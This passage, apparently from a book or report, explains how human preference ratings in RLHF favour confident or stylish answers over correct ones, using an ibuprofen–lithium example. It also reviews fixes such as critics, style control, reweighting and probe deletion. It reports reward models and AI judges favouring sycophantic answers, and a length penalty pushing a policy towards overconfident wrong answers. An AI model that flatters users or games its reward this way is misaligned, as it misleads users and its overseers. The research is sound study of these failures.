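The simplest change is to give raters more time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed four raters as they compared long answers to difficult questions about a document. Choosing between two answers took about seven minutes, while some of Google's contractors had three minutes to audit an answer. At $14 an hour, seven minutes of a rater's time costs $1.63 and three minutes costs $0.70.

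It is unclear how much accuracy would improve for the extra 93 cents. Graeber and colleagues didn't test time separately from the amount of text. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes for a passage that takes about 15 minutes to read, so one more minute probably wouldn't have helped much.

Subject experts may rely less on form, and they also learn more from the content. With the made-up figures for the ibuprofen answers, this extra learning means the wrong answer wins only once w reaches 0.77, instead of 0.5, so expertise would help even if it left w unchanged.

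There is little direct evidence on rater expertise. Wu and Aji's better-educated raters weighed accuracy more heavily than the crowd did, but they weren't specialists and may simply have taken longer. *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which ten people took a reasoning test and then judged whether GPT-4's answers to similar questions were correct. High scorers disagreed with an expert's verdicts 8% of the time and low scorers 34%. But that expert was a single doctoral student, and the paper calls the better group high scorers in some places and "legal experts" in another. Specialists also cost more, and they are laypeople on questions outside their field.

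Reference material helps only if raters have time to find the relevant line. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study and in Wen and colleagues' study could look things up, yet they missed many errors. A task could instead show the short passage that settles the question, such as the paragraph on painkillers in lithium's prescribing information. Someone has to choose that passage, though, and leaving out the warning would make the wrong answer look well supported.

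The task could also let raters say when they can't judge an answer. Suppose 60% of raters can judge the content and choose the right answer 73% of the time, while the other 40% go by tone and choose the confident, wrong answer 77% of the time. If everyone has to choose, the right answer wins only 53% of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12 points. If the second group answers "cannot tell" instead, the right answer wins 73% of the remaining comparisons, and the gap is 1 point. If the second group makes up 60% of raters and everyone has to choose, the wrong answer wins most comparisons.

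Some developers don't let raters call two answers equally good. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset from Nvidia's HelpSteer project, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names as the source of the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. Raters had to say which answer was better and by how much, or that neither was valid. Wang and colleagues ruled out ties to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look harder for differences. Raters could still skip tasks they felt unable to judge.

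"Equally good" and "cannot tell" should be separate options, because "cannot tell" describes the rater rather than the answers. Raters can use either one to avoid comparing the answers. Developers could check for this by including pairs that any attentive person can judge and seeing who still chooses these options. A bigger weakness is that "cannot tell" only helps raters who know they can't tell. Someone who reads the confident ibuprofen answer and feels they have understood it won't choose that option.

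### Separate questions, marked passages and checklists

Developers can ask raters to judge accuracy and style separately. Wang and colleagues had raters score two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing between them. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. But when both answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison recorded something that the scores did not.

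Adding the other four ratings to helpfulness made little difference to the reward model. A model trained on all five ratings scored 92.4 on RewardBench, and one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. On the benchmark's harder conversations, the model trained on all five did better, scoring 85.5 against 84.2. The same people gave all five ratings, so they may have rated an answer they liked higher for correctness too.

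Asking about facts separately doesn't stop an answer's style from affecting judgements of its accuracy. Tone and overall impression seem to have affected even the factual errors that Hosking and colleagues' raters marked. Using different people for each question would stop one rater's style score from affecting their accuracy score, but tone could still affect the accuracy score directly, because the person judging accuracy reads the answer as written.

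Detailed questions also use up the budget. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict people's overall satisfaction with about 5,000 generated images. Some models learned directly from satisfaction scores. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined those predictions. With the same number of images, the direct models predicted satisfaction better. They also cost less if each extra quality costs as much to collect as an overall score.

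This warning is useful but doesn't fully apply to answers about medicine. An AI model, not people, scored the 12 qualities. The test also measured agreement with overall satisfaction, the judgement that may be biased, so a reward model that gave more weight to accuracy than raters do would score worse even if it was better. Detailed feedback did help in a second, controlled experiment, where Collins and colleagues knew which qualities mattered.

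Raters can also mark the passages they like or dislike. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, four raters marked passages in pairs of answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ticked reasons for each mark and then chose the better answer. The task took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing alone. Raters marked about five passages per answer, nearly all of them as disliked. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite produced a new training pair in which the later version was preferred.

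When people compared the models' answers, the model trained on these step-by-step edits had an Elo rating of 1634, and the one trained on ordinary choices had 1465. That difference implies that the first model would win about 73% of comparisons with the second, but the margin of error is wide and only just excludes no difference. Training only on pairs of each original answer and its final rewrite did almost as well, at 1612. The experiment tested marking and rewriting together, so the marks may account for only part of the improvement.

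Marked passages show which sentence a rater objected to, so a developer can tell a complaint about a false claim from one about tone. They are much weaker evidence that the rest of an answer is right. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked their raters to mark every fault, so an unmarked sentence may be right, or the rater may not have thought about it. The raters agreed moderately about which answer was better (0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all about exactly which passages to mark.

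A checklist makes raters consider particular points. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn each prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions. When people scored answers with these lists, their agreement rose from 0.194 to 0.256. Agreement was still low, and higher agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate ratings.

A checklist's usefulness depends heavily on who writes it. A sensible-sounding question such as "Does the answer explain how the body removes each drug?" would pass the dangerous answer about ibuprofen and lithium and fail the correct one, which doesn't mention the liver. "Does the answer say that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels?" separates the two, but only someone who already knew about the interaction would think to ask it. A few specialists can therefore use a checklist to guide many lay raters, but a checklist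 written without that knowledge may just reward thoroughness again.

General guidelines can also be made clearer. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with instructions that defined a complex story as "highly complex and elaborate throughout". They had a language model reconstruct the reasoning that could have led to people's scores, then used it to write step-by-step instructions with fuller definitions. AI raters given the new instructions agreed with people more often. They suggest that human raters might benefit too, but didn't test this.

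### Giving both answers the same style

If both answers have the same style, style can't favour either one. A rater with a w of 0.8 and a β of 4, given the confident, wrong answer and the hesitant, correct one, chooses the wrong answer 54% of the time. Rewriting both in a confident tone leaves a gap of 1 − w, or 0.2, in favour of the correct answer, and the rater now chooses it 69% of the time. A fully coarse rater would guess, because matching the styles removes a misleading cue but adds no information about lithium.

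No published trial seems to have had raters judge the same pairs of answers with and without matched styles, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But rewriting answers to match in style takes little effort. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite both answers in each of their pairs, although they did so to make the answers differ in one feature.

Hedges are the hardest part to match because they also affect what an answer claims. "This may raise your lithium level" claims less than "this will raise your lithium level", and sometimes the weaker claim is the accurate one. If a rewriter deleted every "may", raters would judge claims the original answer never made. It would be safer to keep hedges that qualify a particular fact and remove those that only set a tone, such as "I'm no expert, but". Someone would still have to compare each rewrite with the original, since the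 rewriter can drop a warning or correct a mistake.

Matched pairs also give the reward model no information about which styles raters prefer. It will later score answers in many styles, and may then rely on preferences from its base model, as Zhang and colleagues' reward model seems to have done with bold text. For the user panicking about a presentation, matching a blunt reply and a warm one in style would remove the quality that mattered most. Developers could avoid this by collecting separate style ratings on pairs that make the same claims in different ways. That requires two sets of ratings, so it makes most sense for questions where both accuracy and manner matter.

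### Training raters and rewording the question

The best evidence that developers can change the standard raters apply comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare two paths taken by a delivery vehicle in a video game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules first, so the researchers knew what everyone was supposed to value.

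The researchers tried three ways to get people to judge paths by points earned or by the quality of the decisions. They displayed the relevant figure beside each path, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how far choices moved towards the intended standard.

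| Change to the task | People per group | Towards points earned | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure shown beside each path | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Reworded question | 9 | Small shift | Not distinguishable from chance |

Showing the figure had a strong effect, but a developer who could calculate the right figure for every answer wouldn't need raters. Training raters is more practical. The training included worked examples and practice with feedback, and it worked for both standards until people had to apply what they had learned to a new game. The researchers suspect that learning the harder calculation and then a second game tired people. Untrained participants also already tended to judge by the quality of decisions, which left less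 room for improvement.

Rewording the question took almost no effort but had a much smaller effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people judge by expected results instead shifted them significantly towards judging the decisions. This is a good reason to test a new question before relying on it, even when its meaning seems obvious.

Raters who followed instructions more closely didn't always produce better reward functions either. People trained to judge by points earned did so more consistently, but the reward functions learned from their choices led to worse behaviour than those learned from untrained people's. Points earned on a short stretch of road don't always show where the vehicle should go. Similarly, raters trained to count false statements might do so reliably and still prefer an answer with one fatal error to one with two trivial ones.

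The groups had only nine or ten people each. The statistical tests also compared individual choices, and one person's choices aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. For text, the most promising version is probably to give raters feedback on confident, wrong answers and hesitant, correct ones. Zhou and colleagues' participants learned how far to trust Marvin's tone in much this way, although what they learned wouldn't apply to a later model whose tone related differently to its accuracy.

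Survey researchers have spent decades studying the wording and order of questions. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that RLHF is partly a survey and falls short of the field's standards on construct validity, population definition, aggregation and interpretation. Construct validity means that a question measures what it is supposed to measure. "Which answer is better?" has poor construct validity as a question about accuracy, because raters can answer it honestly without considering accuracy. Population definition specifies whom the raters are meant to represent, which matters when they judge tone but hardly at all when they judge whether two drugs interact.

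D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents rather than a trial of better methods. But experimental evidence exists for a related task, labelling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning*, by Eckman, Kern and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 900 people labelled 3,000 tweets using five versions of the task. Each tweet received three labels per version, for a total of 45,000. The team's results, published in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), show considerable differences between the versions, both in how many tweets people labelled as hateful or offensive and in the predictions of models trained on those labels.

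Differences between versions don't show which version is right, so survey designers usually ask a few people to explain a question in their own words before sending it to thousands. If several raters explain "accurate" as "detailed and professional", the developer can fix the question before paying for the data. These interviews are cheap, but they only uncover misunderstandings that people can put into words.

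### Critics, debaters and false alarms

AI can also help raters find errors. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write critiques of summaries. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws, and the critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic model trained to find mistakes in code. The critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and on naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

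A critic's false alarms can cancel out its benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error. Working alone, a rater catches eight of them, misses 12 and wrongly rejects four sound answers, making 16 mistakes. A critic then flags 16 of the faulty answers and 16 of the sound ones. A rater who accepts every flag catches twice as many errors but makes 20 mistakes, because four errors are missed and 16 sound answers are rejected. If the rater instead dismisses 12 of the false alarms and accepts the other flags, the total falls to eight. The critic is therefore most useful to someone who can tell a good objection from a bad one, which a lay rater may not be able to do.

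Critiques also sound confident and expert, so raters who trust that style in an answer may trust it in a critique. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that text is more persuasive when it makes more claims. If so, a critic that lists five weak objections to one answer and one strong objection to the other could push raters towards the worse answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which two models argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with the debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the options. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. By contrast, only one side argued in Wen and colleagues' study, and training made wrong answers more convincing.

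Part of that difference probably comes from having an opponent who can expose false claims. The debaters could also quote the story, and judges could see whether a quotation was genuine. Without something similar, such as quotations from prescribing information, both sides in a debate about lithium could invent statistics. Debates also take longer to read than a pair of answers.

Later work suggests that what the helper shows raters matters a lot. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant while they checked facts in model answers. It improved their accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This fits the category account fairly well, since a rater can believe a polished explanation without making the judgement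 that a bare quotation requires. People might also have followed a verdict just to save effort.

### Auditing the raters

Even a well-designed task needs checks beyond agreement among raters. Wang and colleagues raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar ratings for each task and dropping tasks without a clear winner. Filtering this way guarantees higher agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right.

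Repeating a few pairs shows whether each rater is consistent. In Alsagheer and colleagues' study, high scorers on the reasoning test gave the same verdict twice 92% of the time, and low scorers did so 45% of the time. Repeats can reveal raters who click at random or have no settled view, like the inconsistent raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues removed, but not raters who judge by surface category.

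Planted errors can be used to measure how tone affects raters' judgement, provided that the same error appears in both a confident and a hesitant version of a response. If raters miss it 40% of the time in the confident version and 25% in the hesitant one, the difference is the effect of tone. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 150 independent ratings of each version. Researchers, including Wu and Aji, have used planted errors in experiments, but in a routine audit raters may learn to recognise them if they are cruder than the errors models really make.

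Requiring raters to justify their choices might make them think harder before choosing. Wang and colleagues had raters justify every preference but had no comparison group that didn't, so the effect on their choices is unknown. Training on the justifications didn't help. A reward model that learned to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a similar model that learned only the verdict scored 90.0.

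Reasons take more effort to collect the more raters have to write. Zhang, Gao and colleagues say that recording detailed reasoning takes much more time and money than giving a label, but the marks and tick-boxes used by CH-Wang and colleagues added only 9%. Wu's experiment with swapped answers suggests that reasons also do not reliably reveal bias. Asking raters for the sentence in a source that supports their verdict is probably more useful, because another person can check it.

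Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for changes in the raters themselves. They suspect that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. An auditor would look for preferences that drift during a session, vary with the recent share of distressing prompts, or jump when the vendor changes its rules. Testing one of their five predictions, that the preference grows with exposure to distressing content, requires rater-level records that only companies hold. They plan a pilot study but report no results.

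An audit could easily miss an important bias. If strained raters give a fifth of the ratings and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall preference for it moves from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap moves by only 0.12 points. But with a KL weight of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of that kind of answer by about 3.3.

Suppose an auditor has one rating from each of 1,000 raters, who work in groups of 200. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 ratings contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error is then about seven percentage points, more than twice the size of the shift. Comparing the same raters early and late in a work shift would reduce this problem, because lasting differences between groups would cancel out. It could also show whether raters favour confident answers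 more as they tire.

### One medical question, from first screen to stored label

The following protocol applies these ideas to the question about ibuprofen and lithium. This combination of ideas is untested, and the votes and most of the costs are made up.

Before any rating, a pharmacist who hasn't seen the answers writes down what a safe answer must include: a warning that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels and an instruction to get advice before combining the drugs. The pharmacist also selects the relevant paragraph of lithium's prescribing information. A language model then breaks both answers into plain sentences in the same format, keeping any "may" that qualifies a fact, and a second person compares the resulting sentences with the original answers.

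The first screen shows only the question, and raters say whether they could check an answer to it using a short extract from the prescribing information. Raters who say no get the same pay, and the task goes to a pharmacist.

The second screen shows the plain sentences beside the extract, with the two answers in random order. For each sentence, the rater marks whether the extract supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The confident answer's statements about the liver and kidneys are both true, so a rater who counted correct statements might still rate it highly. The screen therefore also asks whether following the answer could harm a user.

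On the third screen, the rater judges which answer would leave the user with the more accurate belief about taking the drugs together. The options are "first answer", "second answer", "equally accurate" and "cannot tell". The system saves this judgement before showing the rater any help.

The fourth screen adds an AI critic, which may only quote lines from the prescribing information that bear on a disputed sentence. The rater can then change their verdict, and the system keeps both the original and the revised one so an auditor can see whether the critic corrected more mistakes than it caused.

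Other raters judge style by comparing two versions of the correct advice, one in three tidy paragraphs and one in two heavily hedged sentences. Both versions give the same warning, so raters who prefer clear, confident prose can't end up choosing the dangerous claim.

Three raters judge accuracy and three judge style. The stored record might look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, before the critic | Hesitant answer 2, confident answer 0, cannot tell 1 |
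| Accuracy, after the critic | Hesitant answer 3, confident answer 0 |
| Deciding claim | "The drugs don't interact", contradicted by the extract |
| Could following it cause harm? | Confident answer yes, hesitant answer no |
| Style, same advice in both versions | Confident version 2, hedged version 1 |
| Conditions | Rater's field, time taken, order of answers, version of the task |

If each accuracy rating takes eight minutes and each style rating takes one, the raters cost $6.30 a pair of answers at $14 an hour. Ten minutes of a pharmacist's time at $60 an hour adds $10, for a total of $16.30, not counting the check on the rewrites. By comparison, a single three-minute rating costs $0.70. Reusing the pharmacist's notes for ten pairs of answers to the same question would cut the total to $7.30 a pair. The method is still expensive enough at that price to reserve for questions where a wrong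 answer could hurt someone.

The developers still need one winner for the original pair to train an ordinary reward model. They choose the hesitant answer because raters judged it more accurate. They use the style votes to create a separate training pair, in which a warning about lithium wins over a hedged version of the same warning because it is written more clearly.

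## Correcting the bias after the ratings are in

Redesigning the rating task helps only with ratings that developers haven't yet collected. For ratings they already have, they can add training pairs, change the formula that links rewards to choices, alter the finished reward model, or have an AI judge rate the answers again. All of these need information from outside the ratings, because a coarse rater's choices look the same whether or not a confident tone is a good guide to accuracy. How well a correction works depends largely on where that information comes from.

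### Adding pairs that contradict the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues paired answers with rewritten versions to reveal reward models' preference for jargon and vagueness, then used the same kind of pair to correct it. They created pairs in which one version of an answer exaggerated a feature, marked that version as the loser, and added the pairs to existing preference data. They then trained the reward models further on the combined data. The method is called counterfactual data augmentation because each new pair shows what an answer would look like with more of one feature and little else changed.

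Suppose 1,000 training pairs each have jargon in just one answer, and that answer won 544 times, the rate Bharadwaj and colleagues found in their sample. A reward model whose only input is whether an answer contains jargon will give jargon a bonus of about 0.18 points. Adding 88 pairs in which the answer with jargon loses brings that bonus to zero. Adding 500 instead makes it −0.56, so adding too many pairs would replace a small bonus for jargon with a larger penalty.

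The correction reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, while their RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Noisy votes could explain much of the original disagreement, so no correction could have removed all of it. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, and the average difference fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Noise affects this figure less because it averages over many votes, but the figure can still understate disagreement. If people preferred jargon in 40 pairs out of 100 and the model preferred it in 40 different ones, the difference would be zero even though they disagreed about 80 pairs.

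The outside information here is the researchers' decision that the exaggerated version should be marked as worse. That is reasonable for vagueness but less so for lists, which people liked even when little else differed. The decision also provides no information about accuracy. To correct a bias towards confidence, a developer could pair hedged and confident versions of the same warning about lithium and mark the hedged one as better. With the right number of such pairs, a reward model trained on a fully coarse rater's judgements would stop favouring the dangerous answer. But it would score the dangerous and correct answers equally until it was trained on other data that showed which was right.

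### Controlling for style in voting arenas

Voting sites have a similar problem when they rank models, because a model may climb the rankings by writing longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate by Findeis and colleagues that an AI annotator following a rule to prefer longer answers reproduces 57.1% of human votes in Chatbot Arena. Style control deals with this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

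P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[(sA − sB) + γ(zA − zB)]))

Here sA and sB are the two models' strengths, zA and zB measure a style feature of their answers, such as length, and γ is the number of points voters give for each extra unit of that feature. A regression estimates the strengths and γ from the votes, and the site then ranks models by strength alone.

Suppose model A's answers are typically one unit longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their contests, which implies a lead of 0.41 points. If the regression estimates that a unit of length is worth 0.60 points, A's strength after adjusting for length is 0.19 points below B's, and B moves above A in the ranking. This estimate is possible only because each model's answers vary in length. If A's answers were always exactly one unit longer than everyone else's, no amount of voting data could separate the effect of length from A's quality.

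Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied style control to Chatbot Arena in 2024. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, controlling for length substantially reordered the models, and length seemed to be a dominant style factor in people's votes. But if a model's longer answers also contain more useful content, the style coefficient γ includes some of that content's value, and the correction undervalues thorough models.

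The control can also be incomplete. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, one model's win rate still varied from 23% to 29% when it was asked for answers of different lengths. Style control also leaves the votes behind a ranking unchanged, so a reward model trained on them will learn the preference for length unless its developers include a similar term in training.

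### Giving suspicious choices less weight

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues keep every rating but give each one its own β. An AI judge reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating's β is then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D passes θ. With the illustrative values k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a β of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

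Suppose three raters choose the confident but wrong answer about ibuprofen and lithium, and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, the best fit scores the wrong answer 1.1 points higher. If the judge gives the three wrong choices a D of 0.9 and the right one a D of 0.1, the best fit scores the correct answer 3.6 points higher. Lowering β to 0.5 for all four ratings would instead increase the wrong answer's lead to 2.2 points, because less consistent raters would need a larger gap to produce the same votes.

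The method can reverse the result even when a rater reliably prefers the worse answer, which no positive β can describe, because β depends on which answer the rater chose. In the example, the formula gives a 97% chance of choosing the correct answer and a 48% chance of choosing the wrong one, which add up to more than 100%. The method is therefore better understood as a way of ignoring some ratings than as a description of how raters choose, and the AI judge determines which ratings to ignore.

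For their main test, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 multiple-choice questions covering 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on the first number a person sees. They paired each question's least biased option with its most biased one. Then they simulated raters who usually preferred the biased option, trained reward models on those choices, and used the reward models to train a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Before this training, the Mistral model chose the correct option 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards.

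| Biased choices for each correct one | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, other fixed values of β did about as badly as β = 1, as expected from the example. Random values did no better, so the improvement came from matching β to the right choices. A second model, built on Qwen3, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%. The first model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

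These effects are large, but they come from simulated raters, and the researchers decided which option was biased and how often the raters chose it. The method also had some indirect access to the correct answers. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to find the types on which the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They also chose k and θ by how well the results separated correct choices from biased ones.

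The method's success depended heavily on how well the judge recognised the bias. For the 21 biases that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher. Horter and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a poor judge didn't make the results worse, but the model trained with a fixed β was right only 1.8% of the time overall, so accuracy could hardly have fallen further.

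Bias towards a confident tone may also be harder to detect than the biases they tested. Choosing the sunk-cost option is evidence of the sunk-cost fallacy, but people choose confident answers for good reasons as well as bad ones. Suppose the judge can't tell which answers are right, so it flags every choice of a confident answer over a hesitant one. For the fully coarse rater, who makes that choice 77% of the time, the same β values would produce a reward model that scores hesitant answers about 3.5 points above confident ones, regardless of correctness. To do better, the judge would have to know how ibuprofen interacts with lithium.

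### Removing a direction from the reward model

Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. Just before it outputs a score, the model represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. *One Bias After Another* describes a method for finding and deleting the part of those activations that tracks a surface feature.

To find the part that tracks hedging, the researchers gave reward models many answers in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They averaged the activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p, which they call a probe. They then changed the activations h of every new answer:

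h_new = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point along the probe direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. At α = 1 the model can no longer use that direction. The method needs no retraining and little labelled data.

Deleting the hedging probe's direction does little harm if the model represents hedging separately from correctness. Suppose a reward model scores answers purely along a "correctness" direction. If the probe's direction is at right angles to it, deletion leaves the scores unchanged. If the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.5, deletion leaves 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of the score gap between right and wrong answers. If the cosine is 0.9, deletion leaves only 19%.

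Adding the hedge to a correct answer reduced the accuracy of five reward models, including some of the best available, by an average of 22.6%. Deleting the probe made this drop smaller in all five. Afterwards, the models tended to favour hedged wording on questions they got wrong and direct wording on questions they got right, which is what developers would want.

To test for length bias, the researchers used mathematics problems and compared an incorrect solution with both a short and a long correct one. An older reward model gave higher scores to long solutions. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to prevent that, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Deleting a length probe reduced both kinds of bias. Deleting a probe for an answer's position in a list of options helped in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench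 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% before any correction to 69.3% with all three probes deleted.

The right deletion strength depends on the model. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between each reward model's preference for high confidence and whether it got the question right. Full deletion raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where half-strength deletion left it unchanged. In the second model, full deletion evidently removed some useful information about which answers were right.

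The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers took questions that a reward model answered correctly and added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Deleting a probe for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This fits the example of overlapping directions, since agreeing with a correct user and giving a correct answer are nearly the same thing.

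The researchers also describe a bias they call model-style sensitivity, in which a reward model gives higher or lower scores to text typical of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The researchers expect this bias to be hard to correct by simple means too, because style and content are hard to separate. A developer can write a sentence with and without hedging, but it is much less clear how to write the same answer with and without Llama's style.

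### Replacing the raters

Developers could instead discard the human choices and use an AI judge to compare the same answers. The judge may draw on facts about lithium that most raters don't know, and rating more answers costs little. In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, people rarely objected. Wu also ran a similar test on fifteen AI judges.

Each judge chose between two answers, explained why, and then received a message that misreported its choice, such as "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had chosen B. Nine of the fifteen judges accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. When Wu instead reported the choice correctly but openly pressed the judge to change it, the median judge among the thirteen models with usable results gave way 91.4% of the time.

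The comparison with people isn't fair, because the judges still had their earlier choice in the conversation and the people didn't. When Wu had the judges give their choice without reasons, acceptance of false reports rose significantly in only four of the fifteen. The abstract describes a jump "from near-zero to over 50%", but the paper's example is one model, DeepSeek-R1, which went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges still detected nearly every false report.

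In ordinary rating, nobody argues with an AI judge after it has chosen, so its tendency to give way under pressure may not affect the data much. Its own preferences matter more. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on their rewritten answers. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges' preferences on length and vagueness also differed strongly from people's. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But replacing human raters with judges like these could improve the ratings of medical facts while making the resulting policy more likely to flatter.

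### When correcting one bias makes another worse

Surface features tend to occur together, so a correction to one can affect the others. The Llama model in *Reward Bias Substitution* showed no drift towards overconfidence in ordinary training, but Lamparth and colleagues also trained it with a length penalty, which subtracted λ points from its reward for every 100 tokens. At λ = 8, a 200-token answer lost 16 points, and leaving out a ten-token hedge reduced the penalty by 0.8. Reward models often give hedged answers lower scores anyway, so the penalty added a second incentive to drop hedges.

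The researchers trained twelve policies, four at each of three penalties. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer and state its confidence.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
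| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the policy got more trivia questions wrong while its stated confidence rose. That confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

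Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a penalty and by 43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the additional 19 points and higher confidence for the other four. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as training pressure moving from length to confidence, but they didn't test whether the policy had started to earn more of its reward by sounding confident. Another possibility is that the penalty damaged the model's ability to recall facts in its own words, with the rise in confidence as a side effect.

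The drop in accuracy is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain because the margin of error at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence of how the harm occurs.

The researchers classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original reward. They check whether the answers are actually better and whether any surface feature other than the target has changed.

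| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Contaminated success |
| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution. The classification can also depend on the data developers use to estimate the correction, because human and AI ratings may link length to different things. Lamparth and colleagues call this audit-distribution sensitivity.

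### Why a fixed test set can't certify success

Developers usually check a correction by having the reward model score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no metric calculated from these scores can always distinguish a successful correction from overcorrection or substitution, even if it also uses the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a reward that is the sum of length, confidence and quality, which are unrelated in the test set. The correction removes length from this sum. The proof then considers four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their own answers. The table shows how the correction changes quality and confidence when the KL weight κ is 1, using 0.1 as an example of a small positive correlation.

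| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Success |
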